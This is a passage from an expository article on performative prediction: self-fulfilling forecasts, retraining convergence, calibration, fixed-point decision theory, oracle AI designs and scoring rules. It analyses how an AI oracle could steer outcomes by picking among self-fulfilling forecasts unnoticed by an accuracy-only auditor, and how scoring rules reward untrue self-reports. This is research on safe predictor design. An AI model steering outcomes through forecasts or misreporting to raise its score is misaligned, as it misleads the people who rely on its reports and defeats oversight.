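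Their framework centers on the distribution map D. If the bank deploys a model with parameters θ, D(θ) is the distribution of the resulting data. The response function f is a simple case of D, in which the whole model is a single report and the data are the agent's choices.

The framework has two notions of a good model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that this one brings about. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data it brings about. For self-predictions, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, stability is equivalent to f(p) = p if the loss comes from a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the true probabilities get a better expected score than any others when the forecast can't affect the outcome, so the best report for the distribution f(p) is f(p)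 itself.

A biased coin shows how a stable forecast can differ from an optimal one. The coin lands heads 60% of the time if nobody makes a forecast, and each percentage point by which an announced forecast exceeds 50% raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. A forecast of 60% therefore raises the chance to 62%. The stable forecast is 62.5%, because announcing it makes the chance of heads 62.5%. The optimal forecast under squared error is about 66.7%, although announcing it raises the chance of heads to only 63.3%. This forecast is off by more than three points, but it makes the coin slightly more predictable, which lowers the expected squared error from 0.2344 to 0.2333. A later section covers the problems that the gap between the stable and optimal forecasts causes when forecasters are rewarded for accuracy.

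Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, which limits how far the data distribution can shift per unit of change in θ. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes with the parameters and the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single report under squared error, β and γ are equal, and requiring this factor to be below 1 means that f must have a Lipschitz constant below 1. This is Banach's condition for a unique fixed point, and the paper's proof also uses Banach's theorem.

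Retraining can also converge when this condition fails, as it does in the bank run. But Perdomo and colleagues show that the general guarantee fails if any one of the assumptions is dropped. In one counterexample, the loss doesn't curve. The parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is proportional to yθ. Any positive θ makes the outcome positive, and the best response is then θ = −1. That makes the outcome negative, so the best response becomes θ = 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever, however small ε is. The guarantee therefore requires both a weak response to predictions and a loss that penalizes extreme answers.

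They also ran a simulation with a dataset of loan applicants. A logistic regression predicted who would default, and simulated applicants adjusted some of their features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change these features only a little, but diverged when they could change them a lot. The simulated applicants followed a formula that the researchers chose, so the results illustrate the theorem but don't measure how strongly real borrowers react.

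The threshold of 1 also appears in conformal prediction, a method in which forecasters give a set of outcomes instead of a probability, and the set should contain the actual outcome a promised share of the time. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) proves an impossibility result for sensitivities of 1 or more and gives procedures based on retraining for sensitivities below 1.

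### Training that leaves out the prediction's influence

Training rarely finds the best model in one go. It nudges the model's parameters a little after each batch of examples, in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a model reports p and the trainer scores it by squared error. If A happens with probability q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

If q stays fixed, the slope of this loss in p is 2(p − q), so a training step moves p towards q. When the model's own report affects the choice, q equals f(p) in that round, so the step moves p towards f(p). This is the cautious iteration described earlier, which takes a small step towards the observed result instead of jumping to it. On average, p stops moving only where p = f(p).

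The calculation treats q as a constant even though q depends on p. Programmers can force this with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to use a quantity's value but ignore its dependence on anything else when computing slopes. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has the same effect without one, because the record includes only whether A happened, not how that depended on the report.

If the trainer did include the influence, the slope of the loss would be

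2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of f. The second term usually isn't zero at a fixed point. In the bank run at p = 0.1, it is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so training would push the forecast below 10% even though 10% is accurate. Leaving out the influence removes that push. The training then has no preference among fixed points either, and where it ends up depends on where it started and on chance.

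Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such training converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough, the steps are small enough, and the response at the fixed point is weak enough. Their proof assumes that the trainer uses the exact expected slope. A trainer who sees only individual choices gets a noisy estimate of the slope that is correct on average, and needs to shrink the steps over time for the report to settle.

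They also list ways in which a report's influence on the outcome can re-enter training. A reinforcement-learning algorithm may try out different reports and reinforce those that score well. An engineer may compare several training set-ups and keep the one whose models earned the highest total score. Both methods compare reports by the scores they received, which reflect any effect the reports had on the outcomes. An engineer could reintroduce this influence by accident, because choosing among training set-ups by their results is routine.

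When one neural network produces both the report and the choice, a training step meant to improve the report also changes the network that makes the choice, so f can change during training. The report and the choice may come to agree because the report became more accurate or because the choice moved towards it, and the final error alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

### Reports that are right only on average

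None of these methods can find a consistent report for an agent that has none, such as the threshold agent, which picks A after any report below 1/2 and B otherwise. If each report copies the last result, the reports alternate between 0 and 1. If each report is instead the share of A among all the agent's choices so far, and the first report is 0.6, the agent picks B and the next reports are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7. The reports converge to 1/2. The agent picks A about half the time, so the reports are right on average, but each is at least 50 percentage points away from the actual chance of A, which is 0 or 1 after any given report.

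Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that this happens much more generally. They consider learning algorithms with "no regret", whose average loss in the long run is no worse than that of the best single fixed model in hindsight. If someone runs such an algorithm for many rounds and then deploys one of its past models at random each time, the random mixture is close to performatively stable, whatever the distribution map. This holds even if the response jumps, as in one of their examples, where Wisconsin public schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off.

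Stability of a mixture is a weak property, though. For the threshold agent, the best fixed report in hindsight is 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4, and the mixture does about as well. Oesterheld and colleagues use a stricter notion of regret, which compares the forecaster with an expert who sees each report and knows how the agent will respond to it. An algorithm has no regret by this standard only if its reports become true, and no algorithm can achieve that with the threshold agent.

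Perdomo's randomized forecasts, introduced in the previous section, come from a related result about calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. An online algorithm first runs for n rounds. In each round, it makes a report, the agent chooses, and the algorithm uses the outcome to adjust its next report. Whenever someone then asks for a forecast, the finished predictor picks one of the n rounds at random and gives the report that the algorithm would have given in that round.

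A test can be thought of as a betting strategy. After a report p, a bettor can buy or sell tickets at price p that pay 1 if the agent picks A. The strategy c(p) is the number of tickets the bettor buys, from −1 (selling one) to 1. The profit is c(p)(y − p), where y is 1 if the agent picks A and 0 if it picks B. The predictor passes the test if the strategy's average profit is close to zero.

Suppose the predictor for the threshold agent announces 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. A bettor who always buys one ticket gains 0.51 after the lower report and loses 0.51 after the higher one, so they break even on average. But a bettor who buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51 gains 0.51 every time, because each report differs from the outcome by 0.51.

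Perdomo's guarantee covers any finite list of strategies fixed beforehand, provided that each c is continuous in p. A strategy on the list can still be steep. For example, it might buy one ticket at 0.49, sell one at 0.51 and change smoothly in between. A predictor can limit its gains by mixing reports that are closer together. Against reports of 0.4999 and 0.5001, this bettor trades only a hundredth of a ticket and gains about 0.005 each time. The guarantee doesn't cover a strategy that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50, which would still gain about half a unit each time. Tests may also use other facts about the case, such as a patient's age, so the predictor can be right on average within many groups at once.

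With m tests on the list, the average profit of every one of them is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√(m/n) + 4√((log m + log(1/δ))/n).

The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. With ten tests and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds and 0.012 after a million.

The bound doesn't depend on the response function because the online algorithm works against any opponent who sees each report before choosing the outcome, including the most contrary agent. One such algorithm is K29, which Vovk and others devised in 2005. For each possible report p, it adds up its past errors y − p, giving more weight to errors made at reports similar to p. It then announces a p at which this weighted sum is zero, or an endpoint if the sum never crosses zero. With this choice, the new error can't reinforce the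 old ones, whatever the agent does next. The square of the total weighted error therefore grows by at most a fixed amount per round, so the total grows no faster than √n and the average shrinks like 1/√n.

K29 needs the weighting of past errors to be continuous, because otherwise its weighted sum could jump past zero. The forecaster chooses that weighting, so the tests have to be continuous but the agent's response doesn't.

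*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) shows why the tests must be restricted. Foster and Vohra had proved that a weather forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated whatever the weather does, even in the strict sense that treats 69.9% and 70% as separate forecasts. The theorem assumes that the weather can't depend on which forecast the randomization produced. A self-predicting agent breaks this assumption because it reads its report before it chooses. Foster and Hart's counterexample has the same structure as the threshold agent, with rain on exactly those days when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%. They propose a weaker standard, continuous calibration, which pools nearby forecasts smoothly. A forecaster can meet it without randomizing, even if everyone sees the forecast first.

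They also prove that in a repeated game where players respond continuously to a shared forecast of their own behaviour, the forecast is nearly true in almost all rounds. The same reasoning applies to a single self-predicting agent. If f is continuous, the agent responds almost identically to all reports near p, so their average error is close to f(p) − p. A continuously calibrated forecaster can't keep returning to a region where that average is far from zero. Its reports therefore end up near fixed points almost all the time, even for the contrary agent whose reports cycled between 0 and 1.

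Perdomo warns that a calibrated predictor can still be a poor one. In his example, the agent picks A with probability p + 0.01 after a report p of at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 after a higher report, so no report exactly matches the resulting probability. A predictor that mixes 0.5 with a report just above it passes every continuous test to within any desired error. But its squared error is about 1/4, no better than when predicting a fair coin toss, and it explains none of the variance in the outcomes. If it announced 0 instead, the agent would pick B 99% of the time, and the squared error would be 0.01.

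How serious this is depends on what the forecast is for. A hospital that predicts heart disease wants predictions that distinguish between patients and help prevent the disease, and calibration alone doesn't ensure either. For someone who only wants to know an agent's probabilities, a large squared error isn't a fault in itself, because an accurate forecast of a fair coin has the same error. Announcing 0 lowers the error mainly by making the agent more predictable. In this example, both the 0 and the 0.5 are off by one point, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

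### Many options

With two options and a continuous response, an experimenter who can measure f(p) for any report can find a fixed point by bisection instead of iteration. If f(p) is above p at one report and below it at a higher one, a fixed point lies between them. Testing the midpoint halves the interval, and ten tests locate a fixed point to within a thousandth. In the bank run, a forecast of 50% is too high, so the search continues below 50% and converges to 10%.

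No comparably simple search works for larger numbers of options, because a wrong report no longer shows which way to adjust it. An agent that reports whole percentages has 101 possible reports for two options and 5,151 for three, but about four trillion for ten.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a nearly stable model is computationally hard in general when responses are strong. The result depends on ρ, the quantity εβ/γ in the condition of Perdomo and colleagues. Retraining converges fast when ρ is below 1, but finding a nearly stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is even slightly above 1. PPAD-complete problems, which include finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The hardness result holds even for squared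 error and a distribution that shifts linearly with the model.

For a fixed accuracy, fast methods still exist in a narrow band above 1, but the band shrinks as the required accuracy increases. There is also a proven limit that doesn't rest on any unproven assumption about computation. An algorithm that can only try out models and observe the result of retraining may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This limit concerns the worst case, so an actual agent with many options may be much easier to predict.

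Mixtures avoid the hardness because they solve an easier problem, in which the individual models needn't be stable. Farina and Perdomo explain that a learner that may randomize over past models reaches approximate stability at a rate of about 1/T after T rounds for squared error, whether ρ is below or above 1. Foster and Hart's deterministic forecaster gives nearly true reports when the response is continuous, but with more than two options it has to solve a fixed-point problem of its own in every round. The limit on trials also applies to it, so in the worst case it needs exponentially many rounds before its reports are nearly true.

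These difficulties disappear when the agent's choice probabilities respond only weakly to the reported prediction. If the Lipschitz constant of f is 1/2, then twenty rounds of reporting the last result reduce the error by a factor of about a million, however many options the agent has. Most of the work is in measuring f(p) at each round, since an observer who sees only the agent's choices needs about 10,000 of them to estimate a probability near 1/2 to within one percentage point.

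## Which consistent report is given when there are several

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a man named Bob who is about to try to leap across a chasm. If he jumps while believing to degree x that he will make it, his chance of making it is x, for any x between 0 and 1. So f(x) = x, and every number from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. Bob's confidence matches his chance of success whether he is 90% confident or 10% confident.

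In Greaves's Leap case, Bob's chance of jumping across a chasm equals his degree of belief that he will succeed. Greaves asked which degree of belief would be rational if Bob cared only about the truth. Even if he knows all about the chasm, his legs and the effect of confidence on his jumping, he has no reason to prefer one number, because his chance will match whichever he adopts. Correcting the belief step by step doesn't help either, since there is never a mismatch to correct. One theory that Greaves considers has an agent revise its beliefs until no revision looks more accurate by its current beliefs, and in Leap that theory permits any degree of belief. But Bob presumably cares about more than accuracy, and whatever determines his belief also determines how likely he is to fall.

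Bob forecasts a success, but an agent that forecasts its own choice can have the same freedom. Suppose a friend asks a runner every evening how likely she is to run the next morning, and her answer works on her a little like a promise. If she answers p, she runs with probability

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p for p up to 0.4,

f(p) = 2p − 0.5 for p between 0.4 and 0.6,

f(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p for p from 0.6 upwards.

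The answers 20%, 50% and 80% each come true if she gives them. Repeatedly correcting her answer moves it away from 50% and towards 20% or 80%. She runs on about 73 mornings a year if she always answers 20%, and about 292 if she always answers 80%. Her friend can't fault the accuracy of either answer, so requiring a true report does little to determine how often she runs.

### Choosing the best consistent belief

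In fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), the agent chooses among the consistent reports according to its own goals. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, wrote up the theory and credits the ideas to Scott Garrabrant and several others.

An agent that began with an ordinary probability distribution would be stuck with whichever self-fulfilling beliefs it happened to start with. In FixDT it begins instead with a map b. For each distribution p that it might adopt, b(p) is the distribution it expects to hold if it adopts p. The map is the agent's own estimate of its response function, extended to everything it has beliefs about. An ordinary belief about the weather is the special case in which b(p) is the same for every p. Two rules then pick out the distribution:

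- The epistemic constraint is that b(p) = p, so the agent may not adopt a belief that it expects to refute itself.
- The instrumental constraint is that p has the highest expected utility among the distributions that satisfy the epistemic constraint.

If the runner values a run at 10 and a morning in bed at 0, her three consistent answers are worth 2, 5 and 8, so she answers 80%. With a bad knee she might value a run at −10, and under the same rules she would then answer 20%.

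These maps can also represent partial knowledge. One map might represent only that an event has probability 1/5, and another only that this event and a second one always happen together. In every fixed point of a weighted average of the two maps, both events have probability 1/5 and always happen together, whatever the weights. An agent can therefore treat its hypotheses as maps and average them.

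Demski suggests requiring b to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The justification is that b describes what the agent believes about itself, and continuity limits how exactly it can know itself. The threshold agent, for example, would have to believe that its probability of picking A falls very steeply around 1/2 without jumping. This gives the agent a consistent belief, but not necessarily an accurate one.

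FixDT can also replace the usual notion of an action. Suppose a robot's motor runs whenever the robot believes strongly enough that the motor will run. Then the beliefs "on" and "off" are both self-fulfilling, and the robot starts the motor by selecting the belief that it will start. On this account, an action is any part of the world that responds to the agent's probabilities in this way.

Alex Mennen had earlier argued for the same rule, also crediting Garrabrant. In Mennen's example, a placebo cures a patient who knows it is a placebo, provided the patient believes it will work. The patient will be right either way, so may as well believe in the cure. Mennen also considers an agent that does whatever it expects to do, so every distribution over its actions is a fixed point, as in Leap. Choosing the best fixed point then amounts to the standard advice to take the action with the highest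 expected utility, because a mixture of actions never does better than the best action in it. Mixing can still help if other people know the agent's plan and respond to it, as a striker responds to a goalkeeper.

Mennen raises the objection that the agent could adopt whichever belief has the best results instead of restricting itself to fixed points. The runner, for example, runs 80% of the time if she answers 80%, but 90% of the time if she answers 100%. Mennen replies that nobody can hold a belief for this reason. If the runner adopts 100% because it leads to 90%, then she really expects 90%, and with that expectation she runs 85% of the time. Each further correction takes her closer to 80%.

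The reply works for beliefs but not for reports. The runner can tell her friend "100%" while privately expecting 90%, and if it is the spoken number that affects her behavior, she will run 90% of the time. People who make resolutions do something like this. Honesty therefore requires a spoken or written self-prediction to be a fixed point, but an agent that cares only about results has a reason to report a different number.

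### Learning which reports are consistent

The runner can choose the best consistent answer only if she knows what the consistent answers are, and FixDT makes that hard to learn. Suppose she gives equal weight to the true f and to a more pessimistic hypothesis, under which she runs with probability 0.1 + 0.5p whatever p is. Under the pessimistic hypothesis, she runs less often than she predicts whenever she predicts more than 20%. The average of the two has only one fixed point, at 20%, so she answers 20% and runs on a fifth of mornings. Both hypotheses predict this result, so she can never learn from her record which one is true, and she will never try 80%.

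Demski describes a general form of this problem, in which a false hypothesis pulls every belief halfway towards a bad fixed point. The problem is worse for repelling fixed points. In the kind of learning Demski considers, a hypothesis gains weight when it pulls the agent's probabilities towards what then happens. If the runner answers 78%, she runs 79% of the time, so a hypothesis that pulls her towards 80% gains weight. If she answers 52%, she runs 54% of the time, so a hypothesis that pulls her towards 50% loses weight, even though 50% is a consistent answer.

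The runner doesn't want the 50% answer, but an agent may badly want to reach a repelling fixed point. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs and finds about 5% more of them each week than it forecast. Each time the network honestly raises its forecasts to correct the error, more runs occur. The executives could order forecasts 10% below the honest figure, but the published numbers would then no longer be probabilities, and viewers who worked out the policy would add the 10% back.

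Some commenters replying to Demski play down the problem. One sees nothing wrong with settling for attracting fixed points, and describes an agent that learns which of two devices it controls by watching their records, where the other device behaves like a fair coin. Another compares the agent to someone who never does a handstand under a full moon and so never finds out whether it would bring about utopia, since any agent that always does what it thinks best will miss some options. Demski accepts the comparison.

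A third reply is that repelling fixed points are easy to locate. The runner runs 40% of the time after answering 45%, and 60% after answering 55%, so if f is continuous, some answer in between is consistent. Demski objects that the runner can't make these observations without giving answers she expects to be false, which the epistemic constraint forbids. The response to this objection is that she can try whatever answer she currently believes to be consistent, revise her beliefs when it fails, and try the new candidate.

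This answer seems right about what happens once she tries a report. If she answers 50%, a hypothesis that predicts a 50% chance of running will do better over time than one that predicts 40%. But with the two hypotheses above, she never believes that any report except 20% is consistent, so if she is honest, she never tries another.

A designer can make some beliefs easier to learn than others. If a robot's motor copies the robot's stated probabilities exactly, every belief is consistent and none is an attractor, as in Bob's case. If the motor instead shifts the probabilities a little towards useful outcomes before acting on them, only the best outcomes remain as fixed points, and they are attractors. Demski isn't satisfied with this, because the motor then needs a measure of usefulness. In the limit, the motor makes the decision from the robot's beliefs, as in ordinary decision theory.

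### Oracles that choose among true answers

People build oracles partly to avoid having to give an AI good goals, but the existence of several consistent answers undermines that plan. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and prices rise, while a forecast of a fall makes people sell and prices drop. Since either forecast would come true, the oracle has to know what is good for humanity to give the one that is better for humanity. Its designers therefore face the same problem as the designers of an AI that acts directly on the world.

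An oracle whose only goal is accuracy isn't neutral between fixed points either. Rubi and Johannes point out that it could aim for whichever one makes the outcome most predictable. In Leap, the expected squared error of a belief x is x(1 − x), which is zero when x is 0 or 1. So certainty that Bob will fall scores as well as certainty that he will make it, and both score better than any belief in between.

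A predictor can control a long-run outcome by repeatedly choosing among predictions that would each be correct. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and a predictor announces the probability that it will go up. Any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes correct once announced. If the predictor announces 3/4 whenever the number is below 100 and 1/4 whenever it is above, a number that starts at zero reaches 100 after about 200 steps on average and then stays near it. Every forecast is correct, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

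Bengio and colleagues want to train predictors so that they have no preference between outcomes. In this example, such a predictor has to treat up and down as mirror images, so any pull towards 100 comes with an equal pull towards −100. This rules out steering to 100 from both sides, but not holding the number at zero, which is its own mirror image.

When several forecasts are consistent, this design uses separate, auditable code to choose among them. The code might select the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm. It may also release nothing, and the system withholds any forecast that would raise the probability of harm too far above what it would be without the forecast.

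Another way to avoid the choice is to stop the loop after one round. Rubi and Johannes suggest an oracle that forecasts what would happen if people heard a simpler predictor's answer instead of the oracle's. If the simpler predictor reports a 40% chance that the runner will run, and the runner who hears 40% runs 30% of the time, the oracle predicts 30%. This answer is unique, but it isn't consistent, because the runner who hears 30% runs 25% of the time.

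Asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer also gives a single answer, but perhaps only when there is one oracle. Rubi and Johannes describe two companies that each ask such an oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own forecast stays hidden but accounts for the effect of the other's. The two oracles can settle only on a fixed point, so the problem of several fixed points returns even though neither company asked a self-referential question.

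### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig keeps the self-referential question but removes the oracle's choice among consistent answers, out of concern that the oracle could learn to exploit any rule for making that choice. Instead, the oracle reports a credal set, which is a set of probabilities rather than a single one, and a fixed mathematical rule determines which set.

The response function f now has to cover sets. After an announcement C, the event has a single probability, f(C). If C contains one number, f(C) is the old response to that number. The empty set stands for an answer with no information, and f(∅) is the baseline. Suppose that the runner runs 40% of the time if she declines to answer, and that an interval affects her as its midpoint would. If she answers "between 20% and 40%", she runs 25% of the time, as she would after answering 30%.

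The simplest requirement would be that f(C) lies in C, so that the announced set contains the true probability. This is too weak. The interval from 0 to 1 always satisfies it, and so do many others, which leaves the oracle a choice again. Heitzig therefore defines strong self-consistency. Let F(C) be the set of probabilities that result from C and from every smaller set inside it, including the empty set:

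F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

A set C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. This means that someone who is told C, narrows it down to a part of C and acts on that part will still produce a probability in C, and that every probability in C can be produced this way.

The smaller sets also serve a mathematical purpose. They ensure that F preserves order, even if f does not. If C lies inside D, every subset of C is also a subset of D, so F(C) lies inside F(D). Sets of probabilities, ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice, which is an ordered collection where every group of members has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, an order-preserving function from a complete lattice to itself has a least fixed point. F therefore has a fixed point that lies inside all its others.

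Call C a trap if F(C) lies inside C. The set of all probabilities is a trap. Let M be the overlap of all traps. M lies inside each trap C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since this is true of every trap, F(M) lies inside M. Then F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is also a trap. M lies inside every trap, so it lies inside F(M), and therefore F(M) = M. Any other fixed point of F is also a trap, so M lies inside it.

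Heitzig's oracle reports this least fixed point. The proof doesn't use continuity, so even agents without a consistent single-number report have a strongly self-consistent set.

### The runner's interval

A set of scattered numbers is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers oracles that report only intervals. F(C) then becomes the smallest interval that contains all the resulting probabilities. The least fixed point can be built up from the empty set by applying F again and again. For the runner, the first step gives her baseline of 0.4, and each later step adds the probabilities that result from the answers available so far:

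| Step | Interval so far | Probability of a run after an answer inside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 only | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.25 to 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.4 | 0.225 to 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.225 to 0.4 | 0.2125 to 0.3 |
| Limit | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The baseline stays in the interval at every step, because the empty set lies inside every answer. The lower end falls towards 0.2, so her answer is "between 20% and 40%". If she reports in whole percentages and always rounds the interval outwards, she reaches this answer at the sixth step and it doesn't change after that.

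Heitzig proves that the reported interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there, if two conditions hold. The first is that the response to a single number is continuous and never falls as the number rises. The second is that the response to an interval always lies within the range of responses to the numbers in it.

Building sets up from below is also useful outside the theory of oracles. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies rules that update credal sets over time. It shows that if such a rule is continuous and preserves inclusion, iterating from the smallest set allowed gives the least fixed point and iterating from the largest gives the greatest. Starting from the largest interval is a useful check on Heitzig's answer. For the runner, the interval from 0 to 1 shrinks to 0.1–0.9,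 then 0.15–0.85, and in the limit 0.2–0.8. This final interval has a width of 0.6, three times that of the least interval, so the choice between them matters a great deal.

### What the set leaves out

The runner's interval omits both 50% and 80%, although either would come true if she announced it. Heitzig defends the omission on the grounds that someone who honestly starts from the baseline and keeps correcting the forecast would never reach 80%, because the repelling fixed point at 50% lies between the baseline and 80%. But this makes the answer very sensitive to the baseline. If she ran 49% of the time without answering, her interval would be 20% to 49%, whereas if she ran 51% of the time, it would be 51% to 80%.

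An interval from the baseline to the nearest attracting fixed point would not be an improvement. In Heitzig's example, a startup founder reads a forecast, and single forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are consistent. If the baseline were 0.7, the nearest attracting fixed point would be 0.9, so the interval would run from 0.7 to 0.9. But a forecast of 0.7 leads to a probability of about 0.67, which is outside that interval, and further corrections bring the forecast down to 0.1.

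The same example shows that the least set can be irregular when the oracle may report any set. Heitzig puts the baseline at 0.4 and assumes that ambiguity unsettles the founder, which pulls the probability back towards 0.4. The least set then contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and isolated points up to 0.40, but it excludes both optimistic forecasts.

Heitzig offers a variant for people who don't want to leave out any consistent forecast. It is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every consistent single number. This set is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90 for the founder and 20% to 80% for the runner. The runner's range is so wide that it is of little use to a friend deciding whether to wait for her at the park.

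A set can also be less informative than an available single number. The agent with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p has only one consistent report, 0.4, so there is no choice between reports to make. But it picks A half the time if its answer is removed, and strong self-consistency always requires the set to include this baseline. If intervals affect the agent as their midpoints do, its least interval runs from 0.4 to 0.5. For the threshold agent, the least interval is 0 to 1. No narrower interval is strongly self-consistent, which suggests that the problem lies in the question.

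### Using the choice or removing it

Under FixDT, the runner answers 80% and runs 80% of the time. Under Heitzig's rule, she answers "between 20% and 40%" and runs 25% of the time, less often than if she had said nothing. The rule leaves her no choice of answer, but the answer still affects how often she runs. The rule's advantage is that nobody, and in particular not the system that answers, chose the answer for that effect.

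That matters when people don't trust the predictor's goals. The runner is predicting her own mornings and knows what she wants from them, so she has little reason to give up a true answer that also gets her out of bed. But when an oracle forecasts share prices for millions of people, a less informative interval may be worth accepting to keep the oracle's preferences from influencing the market.

Under Heitzig's rule, people still have to decide whether the oracle may report any set or only intervals, and whether it gives the least set or the even-handed one, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. But they make these decisions once, before any question arrives, and without looking at which outcome they favour. The audited criteria of Bengio and colleagues lie between the two approaches. They let people prefer the safer of two consistent forecasts, which Heitzig's rule doesn't, but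 this requires a definition of harm and a predictor that estimates harm reliably.

The two approaches also require different knowledge. To answer 80%, the runner must know how she responds to high numbers, which she may never have tried. Her least interval depends only on her responses to answers between 20% and 40%. The true f and the gloomy hypothesis agree there, so she would get the interval right without knowing which is true. But she must know how she responds to intervals as well as to single numbers. Heitzig leaves open how an oracle could learn this, since each question yields an outcome only for the report the oracle made.

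## Why rewards for accuracy can favour an untrue report

People who want honest forecasts often pay for accuracy, using a scoring rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome expects the highest score by reporting the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. For a choice between A and B, with p as the reported probability of A, two strictly proper rules are in common use:

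- The quadratic rule gives −(1 − p)² if the agent picks A and −p² if it picks B.
- The logarithmic rule gives log p if the agent picks A and log(1 − p) if it picks B.

Both rules give penalties, so zero is the best possible score. If A happens 60% of the time whatever anyone reports, a report of 60% has an expected quadratic score of −0.24, while reports of 50% and 70% both have −0.25.

Properness depends on the forecaster having no influence over the event. Boeken and colleagues point out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and that he also ruled out influence by the person paying. An agent that predicts its own choice and then reads the prediction before choosing breaks the assumption. If the agent takes its influence into account, the report with the highest expected score is usually false.

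### Accuracy and predictability

Suppose the agent picks A with probability q after reporting p. Its expected quadratic score is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The first term is the squared error of the report. The second is the variance of the choice, which is largest when q is 1/2 and zero when the choice is certain. A weather forecaster can't change q, so its report affects only the first term. For a self-predicting agent, q is f(p), and the agent can also raise its score by making its choice more predictable.

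The size of the effect is easy to work out for a straight-line response,

f(p) = p\* + α(p − p\*),

where p\* is the consistent report and α is the slope. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied a response of this form, in which the true probability drifts part of the way towards the forecast. Chan showed that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation in such a model, and built a simple class of rules that avoids it there.

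The slope of the expected loss, as given in the section on repeated prediction, is 2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p). Here p − f(p) equals (1 − α)(p − p\*), and f′(p) is α, so the loss is flat where

2(1 − α)(p − p\*) + α(1 − 2p) = 0.

Solving for p gives the best-scoring report:

p = (p\*(1 − α) − α/2) / (1 − 2α).

This holds when α is below 1/2 and the result lies between 0 and 1. With p\* = 0.6 and α = 0.2, the agent reports 0.38/0.6, or about 0.633, and then picks A with probability 0.607.

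| Report | Probability of A afterwards | Squared error | Variance of the choice | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.0007 | 0.2386 | 0.2393 |
| 0.700 | 0.620 | 0.0064 | 0.2356 | 0.2420 |

The true report scores worse than a slightly higher one because the higher report lowers the variance by more than it adds in squared error. Raising the report from 60% to 61% lowers the variance by about 0.0004 and adds only 0.00006 of squared error. The squared error grows with the square of the deviation, while the variance falls roughly in proportion to the deviation, so a small enough increase always improves the score. Each further increase adds more squared error than the last, and the score stops improving at 63.3%.

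The formula can also be written as

p − 1/2 = (p\* − 1/2) × (1 − α)/(1 − 2α).

With α = 0.2, the best report is a third further from 1/2 than the true report. For example, an agent whose consistent report is 0.3 would report 0.233. If p\* is exactly 1/2, the agent reports 1/2, because a small move in either direction would not increase predictability enough to offset the error.

A contrary agent's best-scoring report is closer to 1/2 than its consistent report, and giving it moves the agent's choice probability further from 1/2. For example, the agent with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p has a consistent report of 0.6, but its best-scoring report is 0.575, which makes it pick A with probability 0.6125.

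Once α reaches 1/2, the loss no longer curves upwards and the best report is usually 0 or 1. The invented example from the first section, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, has a slope of exactly 1/2. Its consistent report is 0.4, with an expected loss of 0.24. If the agent reports that it will never pick A, it still picks A 20% of the time, but its expected loss falls to 0.20.

The logarithmic rule prevents this extreme, because someone who reports a probability of zero for an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Under that rule the same agent reports about 17.6% and picks A 28.8% of the time, so the report is still off by 11 points. With p\* = 0.6 and α = 0.2, the two rules lead to nearly the same report, which is 0.631 under the logarithmic rule.

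These incentives vary a lot in strength. In the 0.633 example, the agent gains less than 0.001 by misreporting, and a learner with noisy scores might never detect that gain. In the invented example, the agent gains 0.04, about sixty times as much.

### Why changing the scoring rule doesn't cure it

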